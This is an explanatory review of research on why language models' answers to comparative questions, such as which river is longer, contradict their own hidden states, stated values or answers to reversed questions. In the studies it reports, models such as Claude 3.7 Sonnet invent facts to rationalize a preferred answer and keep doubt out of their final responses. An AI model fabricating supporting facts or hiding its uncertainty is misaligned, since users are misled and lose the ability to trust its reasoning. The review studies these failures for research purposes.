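Averaging the scores from the two orders cancels k, the bonus for being listed first, and leaves q, the preference for the Danube apart from order. If q = 1 and k = 3, the score is 4 when the Danube is listed first and −2 when it is listed second. The model therefore names the first river both times, but the average of 1 still favours the Danube. Averaging works only if the bonus is about the same in both orders.

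A bias towards "yes" can make a model answer wrongly even when it scores true comparisons higher than false ones. A model answers "yes" when its score for "yes" exceeds its score for "no". If the difference is 5 for a true comparison and 3 for a false one, the model answers "yes" to both. Raising the cut-off from 0 to 4 corrects its answer to the false one. A researcher can check for this bias by computing the AUROC of the score difference, which doesn't depend on any cut-off, and by fitting a new cut-off on one set of items and testing it on another.

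Finally, the probe may rely on surface features that correlate with the right label, such as how famous a river is. Lehmann and colleagues built a set of questions that controls for this. They sorted questions into 16 groups by whether the larger item was more popular, whether it came first, whether its name was associated with words like "longest", and whether the model's stated values ranked the pair correctly, then drew equally from each group. In this set, the more famous item is the right answer exactly half the time, so a probe that relied on fame alone would score 50%. They used the set to study answers, but it would work equally well for probes.

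Another control is to train a classifier on the text alone. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structured but Silent*, for a task that doesn't involve comparing items. Their probes classified what a user's request involves, such as looking something up, transforming information or changing a booking. They also had OpenAI's GPT-5 draft requests with misleading cues, and kept the 220 that passed another model's checks. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests checking live data, although the request already contains the number it asks for. On these requests, the probes beat the best text classifier by about 20 to 24 percentage points, so they were using more than the wording. On the main test, the models' own classifications were much worse than the probes'. Part of this gap may come from unequal training, because the categories follow the researchers' own rules,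 under which "find a hotel" never counts as a booking, for example. The probes learned those rules from 1,600 requests, while the models saw four examples.

### Disagreement under uncertainty

Early work on such gaps sometimes described them as models lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, argued that this was usually the wrong description, because it ignored how confident the probe and the answer were. They sorted disagreements into three kinds, which look like this for the rivers:

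- **Confabulation:** the answer gives the Rhine a probability of 0.95, while the probe gives the Danube 0.55. The answer is confidently wrong and the probe is close to undecided.
- **"Deception":** the answer gives the Rhine 0.95 and the probe gives the Danube 0.95. Liu and colleagues took this word from earlier papers and didn't mean that the model intends to mislead.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe does better on some groups of questions, the answers on others.

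The experiments tested GPT2-XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021) on yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and factual claims written by crowdworkers (CREAK).

| Questions and model | Accuracy of the answers | Accuracy of the probe | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | 1.1 |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 0.7 |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 2.7 |
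| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 4.5 |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | 12.4 |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 20.6 |

The probe was more accurate than the model's answers every time, but the two rarely disagreed with confidence on BoolQ and SciQ. On BoolQ, the answer was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse, much as in the river table. The probes' main advantage was calibration. When a calibrated predictor gives answers a 70% probability, about 70% of them are right. GPT-J's probes were close to calibrated, while its answers were badly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK.

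CREAK was the exception, with many cases of "deception" but also many confident errors by the probe. The models' answers on it were close to guessing, and Liu and colleagues, who had used only one prompt per experiment, suspected that a better prompt would change the results.

They also combined the two sources:

p = λ × p(probe) + (1 − λ) × p(answer)

Liu and colleagues chose λ on 500 separate examples. Combining the probe with GPT-J's answers then gave 90.5% accuracy on SciQ, higher than either alone, which is good evidence that the answers contained information the linear probe missed. Training also improved the answers. After GPT2-XL was trained on correct question–answer pairs, its answers were more accurate than the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 points on BoolQ.

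### A model that always says yes

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found a much larger gap and traced most of it to a single number. The researchers asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. They used 30 logical structures in each of 20 subject areas to produce 600 valid conclusions, then paired each with an invalid version that differed by one edit, such as adding "not" or swapping two names. The model answered "yes" to all 1,200 problems.

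Villuri and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's hidden states for 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every structure. The probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with 89.8% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.964. Much of this information was also available in the model's output scores. The difference between the scores for "yes" and "no", which anyone with access to them can compute, had an AUROC of 0.887. This difference ranked most valid conclusions above most invalid ones, but its average was 4.6 standard deviations above 0, and "yes" always scored higher than "no".

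A new cut-off, fitted without the structure under test, raised the accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. This splits the gap in two:

89.8 − 50.0 = (89.8 − 81.0) + (81.0 − 50.0) = 8.8 + 31.0

Only the 8.8 points require access to the hidden states, since the other 31 can be obtained from the output. Using the median score as the cut-off worked equally well and required no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

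Showing the model four solved examples had nearly the same effect. Its accuracy rose to 81.4%, the average score moved to almost exactly 0, and the ranking of the conclusions stayed broadly the same. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, which a new cut-off can't explain.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
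| Accuracy when only "yes" and "no" are allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a new cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the score difference | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's free answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "yes" nor "no". A researcher who counted these as errors and compared the result with a probe's would report a gap that has nothing to do with logic.

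The 4B model's results show why item-by-item figures are worth reporting. Its probe scored 95.0%, less than two points above the model's own accuracy. But the probe was right on 52 of the 82 problems the model got wrong (63.4%), and these figures imply that it was wrong on about 30 problems the model got right. The probe and the model therefore disagreed on about 82 of the 1,200 problems, or 6.8%, nearly four times the gap in accuracy.

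To see whether the cut-off explains errors in more than one model, Villuri and colleagues varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options for five models. Across the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the average score moved away from the cut-off (rank correlation −0.93). Meaningless labels caused a different failure, which changing the cut-off can't fix. When "B" meant that the conclusion followed and "A" that it didn't, the 4B model's scores were almost perfectly backwards with one order of the options (AUROC 0.03).

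Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a model's answers are uninformative. If the output scores rank the items well, the cut-off is wrong. If only the probe ranks them well, the model has information that doesn't reach its output. If neither does, a linear probe has found no information that is missing from the answers. They tested this last case with a task in which the model checks a claim about where an ant ends up after moving around a grid. Every false position was the true end of some other path, so a probe given only the claim scored exactly 0.5. On paths of four to six steps, the AUROC was 0.538 for the output scores and 0.581 for the probe on the full prompt. On shorter paths, these rose to 0.587 and 0.704, so the probe found information there that the output mostly lacked.

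The logic results are harder to interpret than the grid results. A probe given only the conclusion still reached an AUROC of 0.817, because an edited sentence often sounds less plausible. But on edits that swapped who did what to whom, the study's closest equivalent to swapping two rivers, the probe's AUROC was only 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. This is good evidence that the model uses the premises, but it comes from a small share of the problems.

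Surface features were a bigger confound when the models wrote their own conclusions. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did. For the 4B model, the features had an AUROC of 0.947 and the hidden states 0.818 under the strict definition of a correct conclusion. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot without a probe.

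Villuri and colleagues only tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and didn't test comparisons of quantities, so it is unclear how much of the gap for rivers a new cut-off would close. A new cut-off should still be the first thing to try on questions like "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?", because it takes little compute and doesn't require access to hidden states.

### When does a representation count as a belief?

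Even if a gap survives all these controls, it would not by itself show that the model believes the Danube is longer. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for an internal representation of truth to count as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

The first requirement is accuracy on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, such as comparisons of well-known rivers rather than obscure streams. Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of true, since a model could learn falsehoods from bad training data, but reasonableness is much harder to test. Accuracy alone is too weak a requirement. When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts in earlier work, probes that had scored over 80% fell to between 40% and 60%.

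Coherence is the criterion for which comparisons are most useful, because their logic is so strict. If p is the probability that a probe assigns to a claim, it should satisfy

p(Danube longer than Rhine) = p(Rhine shorter than Danube),

p(Danube longer than Rhine) + p(Danube not longer than Rhine) = 1, and

p(Danube longer than Thames) ≥ p(Danube longer than Rhine) + p(Rhine longer than Thames) − 1.

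The last line follows from transitivity. If the probe gives 0.9 to each of the two links, it must give at least 0.8 to the claim about the Danube and the Thames. Herrmann and Levinstein say that "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" should not get very different scores. The second sentence is weaker because it allows for a tie, so its score may be higher but not lower. Coherence isn't sufficient either, since a probe that tracks whether "most people believe that the Danube is longer" could pass many of the same tests.

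Uniformity requires the same method of reading truth to work across subjects, so a direction found with numbers should also work for rivers and cities. LLaMA-2-13B's most prominent directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" would fail this test because they pointed opposite ways. Herrmann and Levinstein defend the criterion on practical grounds. A model could track truth differently in every domain, but then nobody could read its beliefs about a new domain.

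The use criterion is a demanding form of causal agreement because it requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine someone who wants to save money and is choosing between a $50 record player and a $75 one. If a researcher pushes the representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood, the model should recommend the $75 player as the cheaper one. This is a better test than asking whether 75 is bigger than 50, because a belief should affect the decisions that depend on it and not just the answer to one question.

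These criteria concern a representation of whether a sentence is true, so they don't fit a two-part encoding very well. A model could store both rivers' lengths accurately and use them in every comparison without representing "The Danube is longer than the Rhine" as true until someone asks. It would be odd to say such a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories allow for beliefs without such a representation. They look for one because they think a language model's behaviour is too limited a guide to its beliefs.

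Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against the four criteria, using linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which supports the use criterion. Training the probes on varied data produced directions that worked consistently across domains. This is a weaker form of uniformity than a direction learned from one subject that also works on another, because the probes were trained on several subjects. Coherence was only moderate, so a high score for "The Danube is longer than the Rhine" doesn't guarantee a consistent score for its converse.

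## How often do comparative answers contradict what the model holds, and why?

Researchers have checked comparative answers against a probe on the model's hidden states, the values the model states for each item, and its answer to the reversed question. The rate of contradiction ranges from nearly half of all answers to fewer than one in a thousand pairs of questions. Much of that range comes from the choice of test and model.

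### How large are the gaps?

The widest gap appears in the February 2026 study by Yuchi and colleagues, in which models compared numbers in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models compared numbers in the same notation perfectly, so the errors came from mixing notations. The researchers trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the question, using 8,000 pairs, and tested it on 1,600 new ones.

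| Model | Answers correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 94.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92.1% | hidden states not public |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2% | hidden states not public |

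So by the end of the question, the hidden states contain enough information to rank new pairs of the same kind. This doesn't show that the models made the right comparison and then gave the wrong answer. Apart from the unequal training, the probed hidden states and the answers came from different runs. The prompt for the probes contained only the question, while the prompt for the answers also contained a solved example.

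The solved example distorted the answers of at least one model. When the two numbers in the example were swapped, Llama 2 7B switched to naming the other position in every question. It was copying the position of the example's answer, so its answers are little evidence of whether it can compare numbers. Every model improved when given up to five examples whose answers alternated between the two positions. But when the two numbers in a question were within about 7% of each other, the small models still did about as well as guessing, and the two GPT-4.1 models got 75% to 85% right.

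For remembered facts, the best evidence is the 2025 study by Lehmann and colleagues. It covers river length, stadium capacity, mountain elevation, building height, university enrolment, city and country populations, atomic number, the hotness of peppers, and social media follower counts. The researchers took up to 1,000 well-known items for each property and paired each item with one from the lower half of the scale and one from the upper half. They tested ten open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on every pair, using the 12 prompts described earlier.

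Ranking items by the values a model gave for them produced the right answer much more often than asking the model to compare them directly. The smallest models were barely better than chance at direct comparison. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate values than some much larger models but compared items less accurately.

Lehmann and colleagues call these values the model's "internal" knowledge, but they come from its output, not its hidden states, so the study shows a conflict between two kinds of answer. The method also favored the stated values over the comparisons. The researchers used only the most confident of three responses for each value, and if a response contained several numbers, they took the one closest to the truth. For the comparisons, they counted all 12 prompts. They also left out the 11% of cases in which Llama 3 8B failed to give a usable answer. These choices probably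 widen the gap a little, but it seems too large and consistent for them to explain all of it.

### Yes to both questions

Models also contradict themselves when a researcher reverses the question. The Ajay is a river in India, and the Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" 198 times out of 200 when asked whether the Ajay lies south of the salt flat. But it also answered "no" 126 times out of 200 when asked whether the salt flat lies south of the Ajay.

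The example comes from Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They built 4,834 pairs of reversed yes-or-no questions about 29 sets of facts, such as the release dates of films, the lengths of books and the locations of cities. They chose fairly obscure items whose values were close but not too close, and told the models to reason step by step before answering. Each model answered each question ten times. A pair counted as a contradiction only if it met three conditions:

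- The model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other.
- Across all questions with the same topic and wording, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question it did worse on was one where the right answer went against that lean.

These conditions exclude most random guessing, so the rates can't be compared with ordinary order-swap consistency. The researchers then used another model to classify how the written reasoning supported the contradictory answers. It looked for changed facts, such as a different release date for the same film, and for switched arguments, such as refusing to compare places on different continents in one question but not the other.

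| Model | Contradictory pairs | Of these, with changed facts | Of these, with switched arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% | 51% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 67% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 76% | 28% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 99% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without chat training | 3.25% | 73% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 36% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | 88% | 41% |
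| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 14% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 68% | 22% |

The remaining models scored under 0.5%. They were two versions of GPT-4o (0.49% and 0.37%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.45%), DeepSeek R1 (0.37%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.14%), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (0.25% with a large budget for reasoning and 0.04% with a small one).

The lowest contradiction rates are hard to interpret because they are below the share of question pairs that were still ambiguous, which one researcher estimated at about 2% after checking a sample by hand. For instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the larger budget contradicted itself about whether Mérida has a smaller area than Pavlohrad, but published figures for Mérida's area differ by a factor of two. However, about 76% of the contradictions in the eight most consistent models still met the conditions when the researchers collected many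 more responses, so most were not due to chance in sampling.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published the same test on the leading models of 2026. The closest results are for models that judge which of two texts is better. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) presents each pair in both orders and measures how far the first text's share of wins is from 50%. The difference was 3.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and at least 5 for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2. A 5-point difference means that the order decided the verdict for at least 10% of pairs. Order therefore still affects newer models' verdicts, but two texts can be about equally good, so we can't infer much from this about how often the same models would contradict themselves about rivers.

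### Four possible causes

Suppose a model gives the right lengths for the Rhine and the Danube but still answers that the Rhine is longer. This could happen for at least four reasons, and each suggests a different way to reduce the errors.

| Cause | What happens with the rivers | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | The model picks the river in a favoured position, or the more famous one | Asking in both orders and averaging the scores |
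| Uncertainty | The model has only a vague idea of one length, so small influences decide | Pairs with a wider gap, or permission to say "I don't know" |
| Faulty readout | The hidden states rank the Danube first, but the output doesn't follow them | A new cut-off, or training on the answers |
| Different routes | The comparison brings up different facts from the direct question about length | Writing down both lengths before comparing |

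### Position, fame and association

Shortcuts clearly affect small models. Lehmann and colleagues measured their effect on the balanced set of questions by computing a risk ratio for each cue:

RR = (accuracy when the cue favours the right answer) / (accuracy when it favours the wrong one)

A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. If a model is right 80% of the time when the longer river comes second and 40% of the time when it comes first, the ratio for order is 2.

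| Cue | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| The larger item is in the favoured position | The strongest shortcut in every model, almost 2 for Qwen3 1.7B |
| The larger item is more famous | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| The larger item's name is associated with words like "longest" | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's stated values rank the pair correctly | Rises with size, to about 1.5 in the largest models |

For most of the small and medium-sized models, the order of the names mattered more than whether the model's stated values were right. The evidence about order is also the most reliable, because a researcher can swap two names without changing anything else. Fame and association can't be varied separately from the item, so something else about famous rivers could be responsible for the effects attributed to them. Lehmann and colleagues estimate that even a fairly weak hidden factor could explain both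 effects.

The balanced set shows how strongly a cue can influence an answer, but not how often it determines an ordinary one. To estimate that frequency, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict each model's choices from the three shortcuts alone. They then sorted the answers by whether they matched this prediction and whether they matched the model's stated values.

| Do the stated values match the answer? | Do the shortcuts match it? | How Lehmann and colleagues interpret it |
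|---|---|---|
| yes | no | The model used its values |
| yes | yes | Either could explain the answer |
| no | yes | The model took a shortcut |
| no | no | Unexplained |

When the shortcuts and a model's own stated values favored different answers, the smallest models more often gave the answer that matched the shortcuts, while the larger models more often gave the one that matched their values. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B often followed the shortcuts against their stated values, which is consistent with their poor comparisons.

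In most models, few of the answers that contradicted the model's stated values were left unexplained by the shortcuts, which is good evidence that the shortcuts have a real effect. If these contradictions came only from random error in comparing the values, the shortcuts would match about half of them by luck, so there would be roughly as many unexplained answers as "shortcut" ones. The smallest model, Llama 3 1B, had many unexplained answers, and noise seems a fair description of those.

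When an answer matched both the values and the shortcuts, the researchers asked the question again with the two names swapped. The swap changed many of the small and medium-sized models' answers. In the larger models, about 30% of the answers stayed the same even though the shortcuts now predicted the opposite, so the values probably decided them. For about half of the larger models' answers, the values and shortcuts still agreed after the swap.

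A model's preference for the first or second item can appear early in training and fade later. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) follows the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 through training. After 84 billion tokens, when the model compared birth years, it picked whichever person came second in 72.5% of pairs and was right in both orders for only 19.5%. After a trillion tokens, when it compared the box office takings of films, it showed the opposite preference, picking whichever film came first in 42.3% of pairs. The preferred position therefore isn't fixed, and a correction that works for birth years could make comparisons of films worse.

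### When the model isn't sure

Larger models follow their stated values more when those values are far apart. Lehmann and colleagues compared the gap between the two stated values in answers that matched only the stated values with the gap in answers that matched only the shortcuts. They measured the difference using Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. It rose from about 0.04 in the models with 1 billion parameters to about 0.79 in those with 32 billion. The larger models also used shortcuts more often when their stated values were inaccurate or changed with the wording of the question.

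Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models choose sensibly between two strategies, but a simpler account also fits the data. If the real preference q in the earlier formula for position bias grows with the gap between the two values, it outweighs the position bonus k for the Danube and the Rhine, but not for two rivers of nearly the same length. The model would then seem to switch strategies even though it always did the same thing. A low *d* in the small models would mean that the gap hardly affects q. The researchers say that this analysis doesn't identify causes.

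In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), models chose which of two texts was easier for students to understand. Their verdicts depended on the order in which the texts were presented, mostly when teachers had ranked the texts close together. Models that were less consistent across orders also produced more non-transitive verdicts, such as judging A easier than B, B easier than C, and C easier than A, with a correlation of 0.93.

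A model can also invent facts when it is uncertain. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking whether the Hindi film *Taal* came out later than the Tamil film *Puratchikkaaran*. It answered "yes" 25 times out of 25, and "yes" to the reversed question 23 times out of 25. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but changed the date of *Puratchikkaaran* to fit its answer, for example to 1990 or 2013. Without extended thinking, the model replied that it didn't know when *Puratchikkaaran* came out. With extended thinking, some doubt appeared in 32% of its reasoning, but never in the final response.

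A larger reasoning budget made this problem slightly worse. With the small budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave at least one "unknown" response to 27% of the questions. With the large budget this fell to 6.5%, and in some of these cases the model's reasoning had produced an invented justification. If uncertainty fully explained the contradictions, letting models answer "N/A" should remove most of them. This option cut the contradiction rate from 0.49% to 0.06% for one version of GPT-4o and roughly halved it for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the rate only fell from 13.49% to 12.81% for GPT-4o mini, and it rose slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking. GPT-4o mini, at least, either has another problem or doesn't detect its own uncertainty.

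### One value per item, or several?

So far, "the model's value" for a river has meant a single number with some noise around it. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that idea in September 2026. If each item has one value, and every value has random noise of the same kind, then a model's choices must obey

p(A over C) ≥ max{p(A over B), p(B over C)}

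whenever it prefers A to B and B to C at least half the time. For example, a model that picks the Danube over the Rhine 80% of the time and the Rhine over the Thames 70% of the time must pick the Danube over the Thames at least 80% of the time.

The researchers asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 US cities by population and among 50 isotopes by half-life, and to judge jokes and moral dilemmas. They used four wordings and presented each pair in both orders. For nearly every combination of model and task, the answers contradicted one another more often than a single ordering with noise would allow. This was also true within each wording and order, so position bias can't be the whole cause.

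They then described the choices as a mixture of several orderings:

p(A over B) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θₖ(A) − θₖ(B))]

Here πₖ is how often ordering k applies, θₖ(A) is A's score in that ordering, αₖ is the share of choices made at random, and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. With a single ordering and no random choices, this becomes the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank items from pairwise choices. The effective number of orderings is 1 if one ordering accounts for every choice and 2 if two orderings each account for half.

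| Model | Orderings for city populations | Orderings for half-lives |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.11 | 2.97 |

A single ordering isn't necessarily a good one. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model with very little knowledge of half-lives may produce one uninformative ranking, while a model with partial knowledge produces several. The figures above 4 are uncertain because the method allowed at most five orderings and recovered them less well in simulations with five. The fit for Qwen 3.6 on half-lives also had technical problems.

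To check that the extra orderings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers predicted choices on held-out pairs. The mixture clearly improved predictions for half-lives, but helped little or not at all for populations. They attribute this to the population choices being close to a single ordering, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where four of the seven models have more than two orderings. The claim that several orderings predict better than one is therefore weak for city populations.

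Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked it 41st of the 50 cities in its most common ordering and third in two others, which together account for 41% of choices. The model seems to hold more than one estimate of Denver's size. Triples of cities that included Denver broke the rule 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% on average.

This is evidence against one fixed value per item with equal noise, but a model could still compare two values each time and not always retrieve the same value for Denver. A model could also break the rule with a single central value per item if its estimates are much less certain for some items than for others. Suppose it estimates the Danube at 2,850 km and the Rhine at 1,230 km, each give or take 100 km, and an obscure river at 900 km, give or take 1,500 km. With normally distributed errors, it would rank the Danube over the Rhine almost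 every time and the Rhine over the obscure river 59% of the time, but the Danube over the obscure river only 90% of the time, which breaks the rule. Chawla and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism inside the models, and hidden states would be a better place to look for one.

### Faulty readout and different routes

In the mixed-notation questions, the errors may arise partly because the models don't fully use the information in their hidden states. The models' answers generally got worse as the numbers got longer, but the probes stayed accurate. Yuchi and colleagues also found that models with more accurate probes in the first three layers gave more accurate answers. They suspect that information that becomes clear only in late layers comes too late for the model to use. This is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across seven models, and a generally better model might do well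 on both measures for other reasons.

With yes-or-no questions, a readout problem could be a bias towards one answer, like the misplaced cut-off in Qwen3-0.6B. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such a bias in Llama 3.3 70B before it began to reason. They used a linear probe on hidden states from the prompt to predict how often the model would say "yes" to questions of a given type. The probe accounted for 67% of the variation on topics left out of its training data. This was the best result from many layers and token positions, so it is probably a little high. Still, it suggests that the topic and wording push the model towards an answer before it writes anything.

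However, readout doesn't seem to be the only problem, because the model's reasoning often changes when the question is reversed. Arcuschin and colleagues found some cases where the model reasoned the same way both times and then gave the wrong final answer, but these were less common than changed facts and switched arguments. Among the models with enough contradictions to analyse, the median share that involved changed facts alone was 52%. A further 18% involved switched arguments with the same facts. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the locations of two Californian zip codes. In two of its ten responses to one question, it claimed that zip codes increase from west to east. In three of its responses to the reversed question, it claimed that they increase from east to west.

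The researchers interpret this as rationalization, in which the model leans towards an answer and then writes reasoning to fit. They acknowledge that the order of the names may instead affect which facts the model recalls, and one of their examples seems to fit this explanation better. When they asked GPT-4o whether Zhao E died earlier than Bernard degli Uberti, an Italian cardinal who died in 1133, it always described her as a woman of the Han dynasty and answered correctly. With the names reversed, it described her as a 12th-century poet in six of ten responses. But it still got the final answer right seven times out of ten, so in most cases the new identity didn't support a wrong answer.

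Other changes of wording also affect models' answers. The models Lehmann and colleagues studied tended to be less accurate when asked for the smaller item instead of the larger one, though the difference was negligible for Qwen3 32B. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Shafiei and colleagues with maths problems that were logically equivalent but contained "more", "less" or "equal". The models' answers shifted towards whichever word the problem used. A model that looked up two values and compared them wouldn't do this, unless the word also influenced its answer directly. Models could also use a separate lookup for each direction of a comparison, since editing a stored name in Gemma 3 27B changed its answer to one family-tree question but not to the reverse question.

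### Does written reasoning help?

Models contradict the values they hold less often when they reason before answering, though not always because they compare the right values. Lehmann and colleagues let three Qwen3 models write out intermediate steps in thinking mode, using up to 1,024 tokens. Accuracy on comparisons rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and so did agreement with the values the models had stated without thinking. In the 8B and 32B models, order, fame and association no longer had much effect on the balanced set, but order still had a strong effect on Qwen3 1.7B.

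Even when a model writes down both values, contradictions with its own values are not rare. The researchers read a sample of the reasoning and found several causes. Sometimes the model settled on an answer first and then produced numbers to support it, and sometimes it skipped the reasoning or ran out of tokens. It also recalled different numbers while reasoning than it had stated before. Asked directly for the heights, Qwen3 32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 m and Grand Colombier at 1,686 m. When it reasoned about which was lower, it put them at about 1,482 m and 1,547 m, and answered "Mount Davis". This is correct, since the real heights are 979 m and 1,534 m, but it counts as a contradiction because the earlier values had the opposite order.

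Every model in the reversed-question tests reasoned in writing, so reasoning alone doesn't prevent contradictions. Models specially trained for long reasoning mostly contradicted themselves less often. DeepSeek R1's rate was 0.37%, compared with 1.23% for DeepSeek V3, and extended thinking reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate from 1.84% to at most 0.25%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had rates below 0.5% without such training.

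Two other studies give reason to doubt how much the written steps contribute to the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced the reasoning with dots, and for 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases. Incorrect reasoning changed the answer more often, so the text could still influence the models even where they didn't need it. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) looks at 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same item under different conditions. The two pieces of reasoning had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.82 when the answers agreed and 0.14 for reasoning about unrelated items. Neither study used comparisons of quantities like river lengths, but they show that plausible reasoning is weak evidence about where an answer came from.

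### Can training close the gap?

Besides ordinary fine-tuning, the further training on the task that removed most of the errors on mixed notation, Yuchi and colleagues tried a version that also targets the hidden states. They attached a probe to a layer 90% of the way through the model and added its error to the quantity that training minimizes:

L = L(answer) + 0.02 × L(probe)

L(answer) penalizes the model for wrong answers, and L(probe) penalizes hidden states from which the probe can't tell which number is larger.

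| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the probe's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
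| Average | 57.3% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

The extra term raised the average by 3.22 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, removing over a third of the remaining errors. But about half of the total gain came from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the two Llama models without DeepSeek's training hardly changed.

Yuchi and colleagues present this as evidence that better internal representations cause better answers. It gives some support for that claim, because the extra term acts directly on the hidden states. But the term also gives the model a second training signal about which number is larger, and it changes the earlier layers along with the one the probe reads. A similar term that rewarded hidden states for encoding the size of each number brought no improvement, perhaps because the models already encoded the sizes very accurately. All the training and testing used one kind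 of question, so the results don't show whether the same method would help with comparisons between rivers.

Arcuschin and colleagues suggest penalizing a model during training when it gives the same answer to a question and its reversed version, though they haven't tested this. The penalty would target the contradictions directly, but training would also have to reward correct answers, since a model can be consistent and still wrong.
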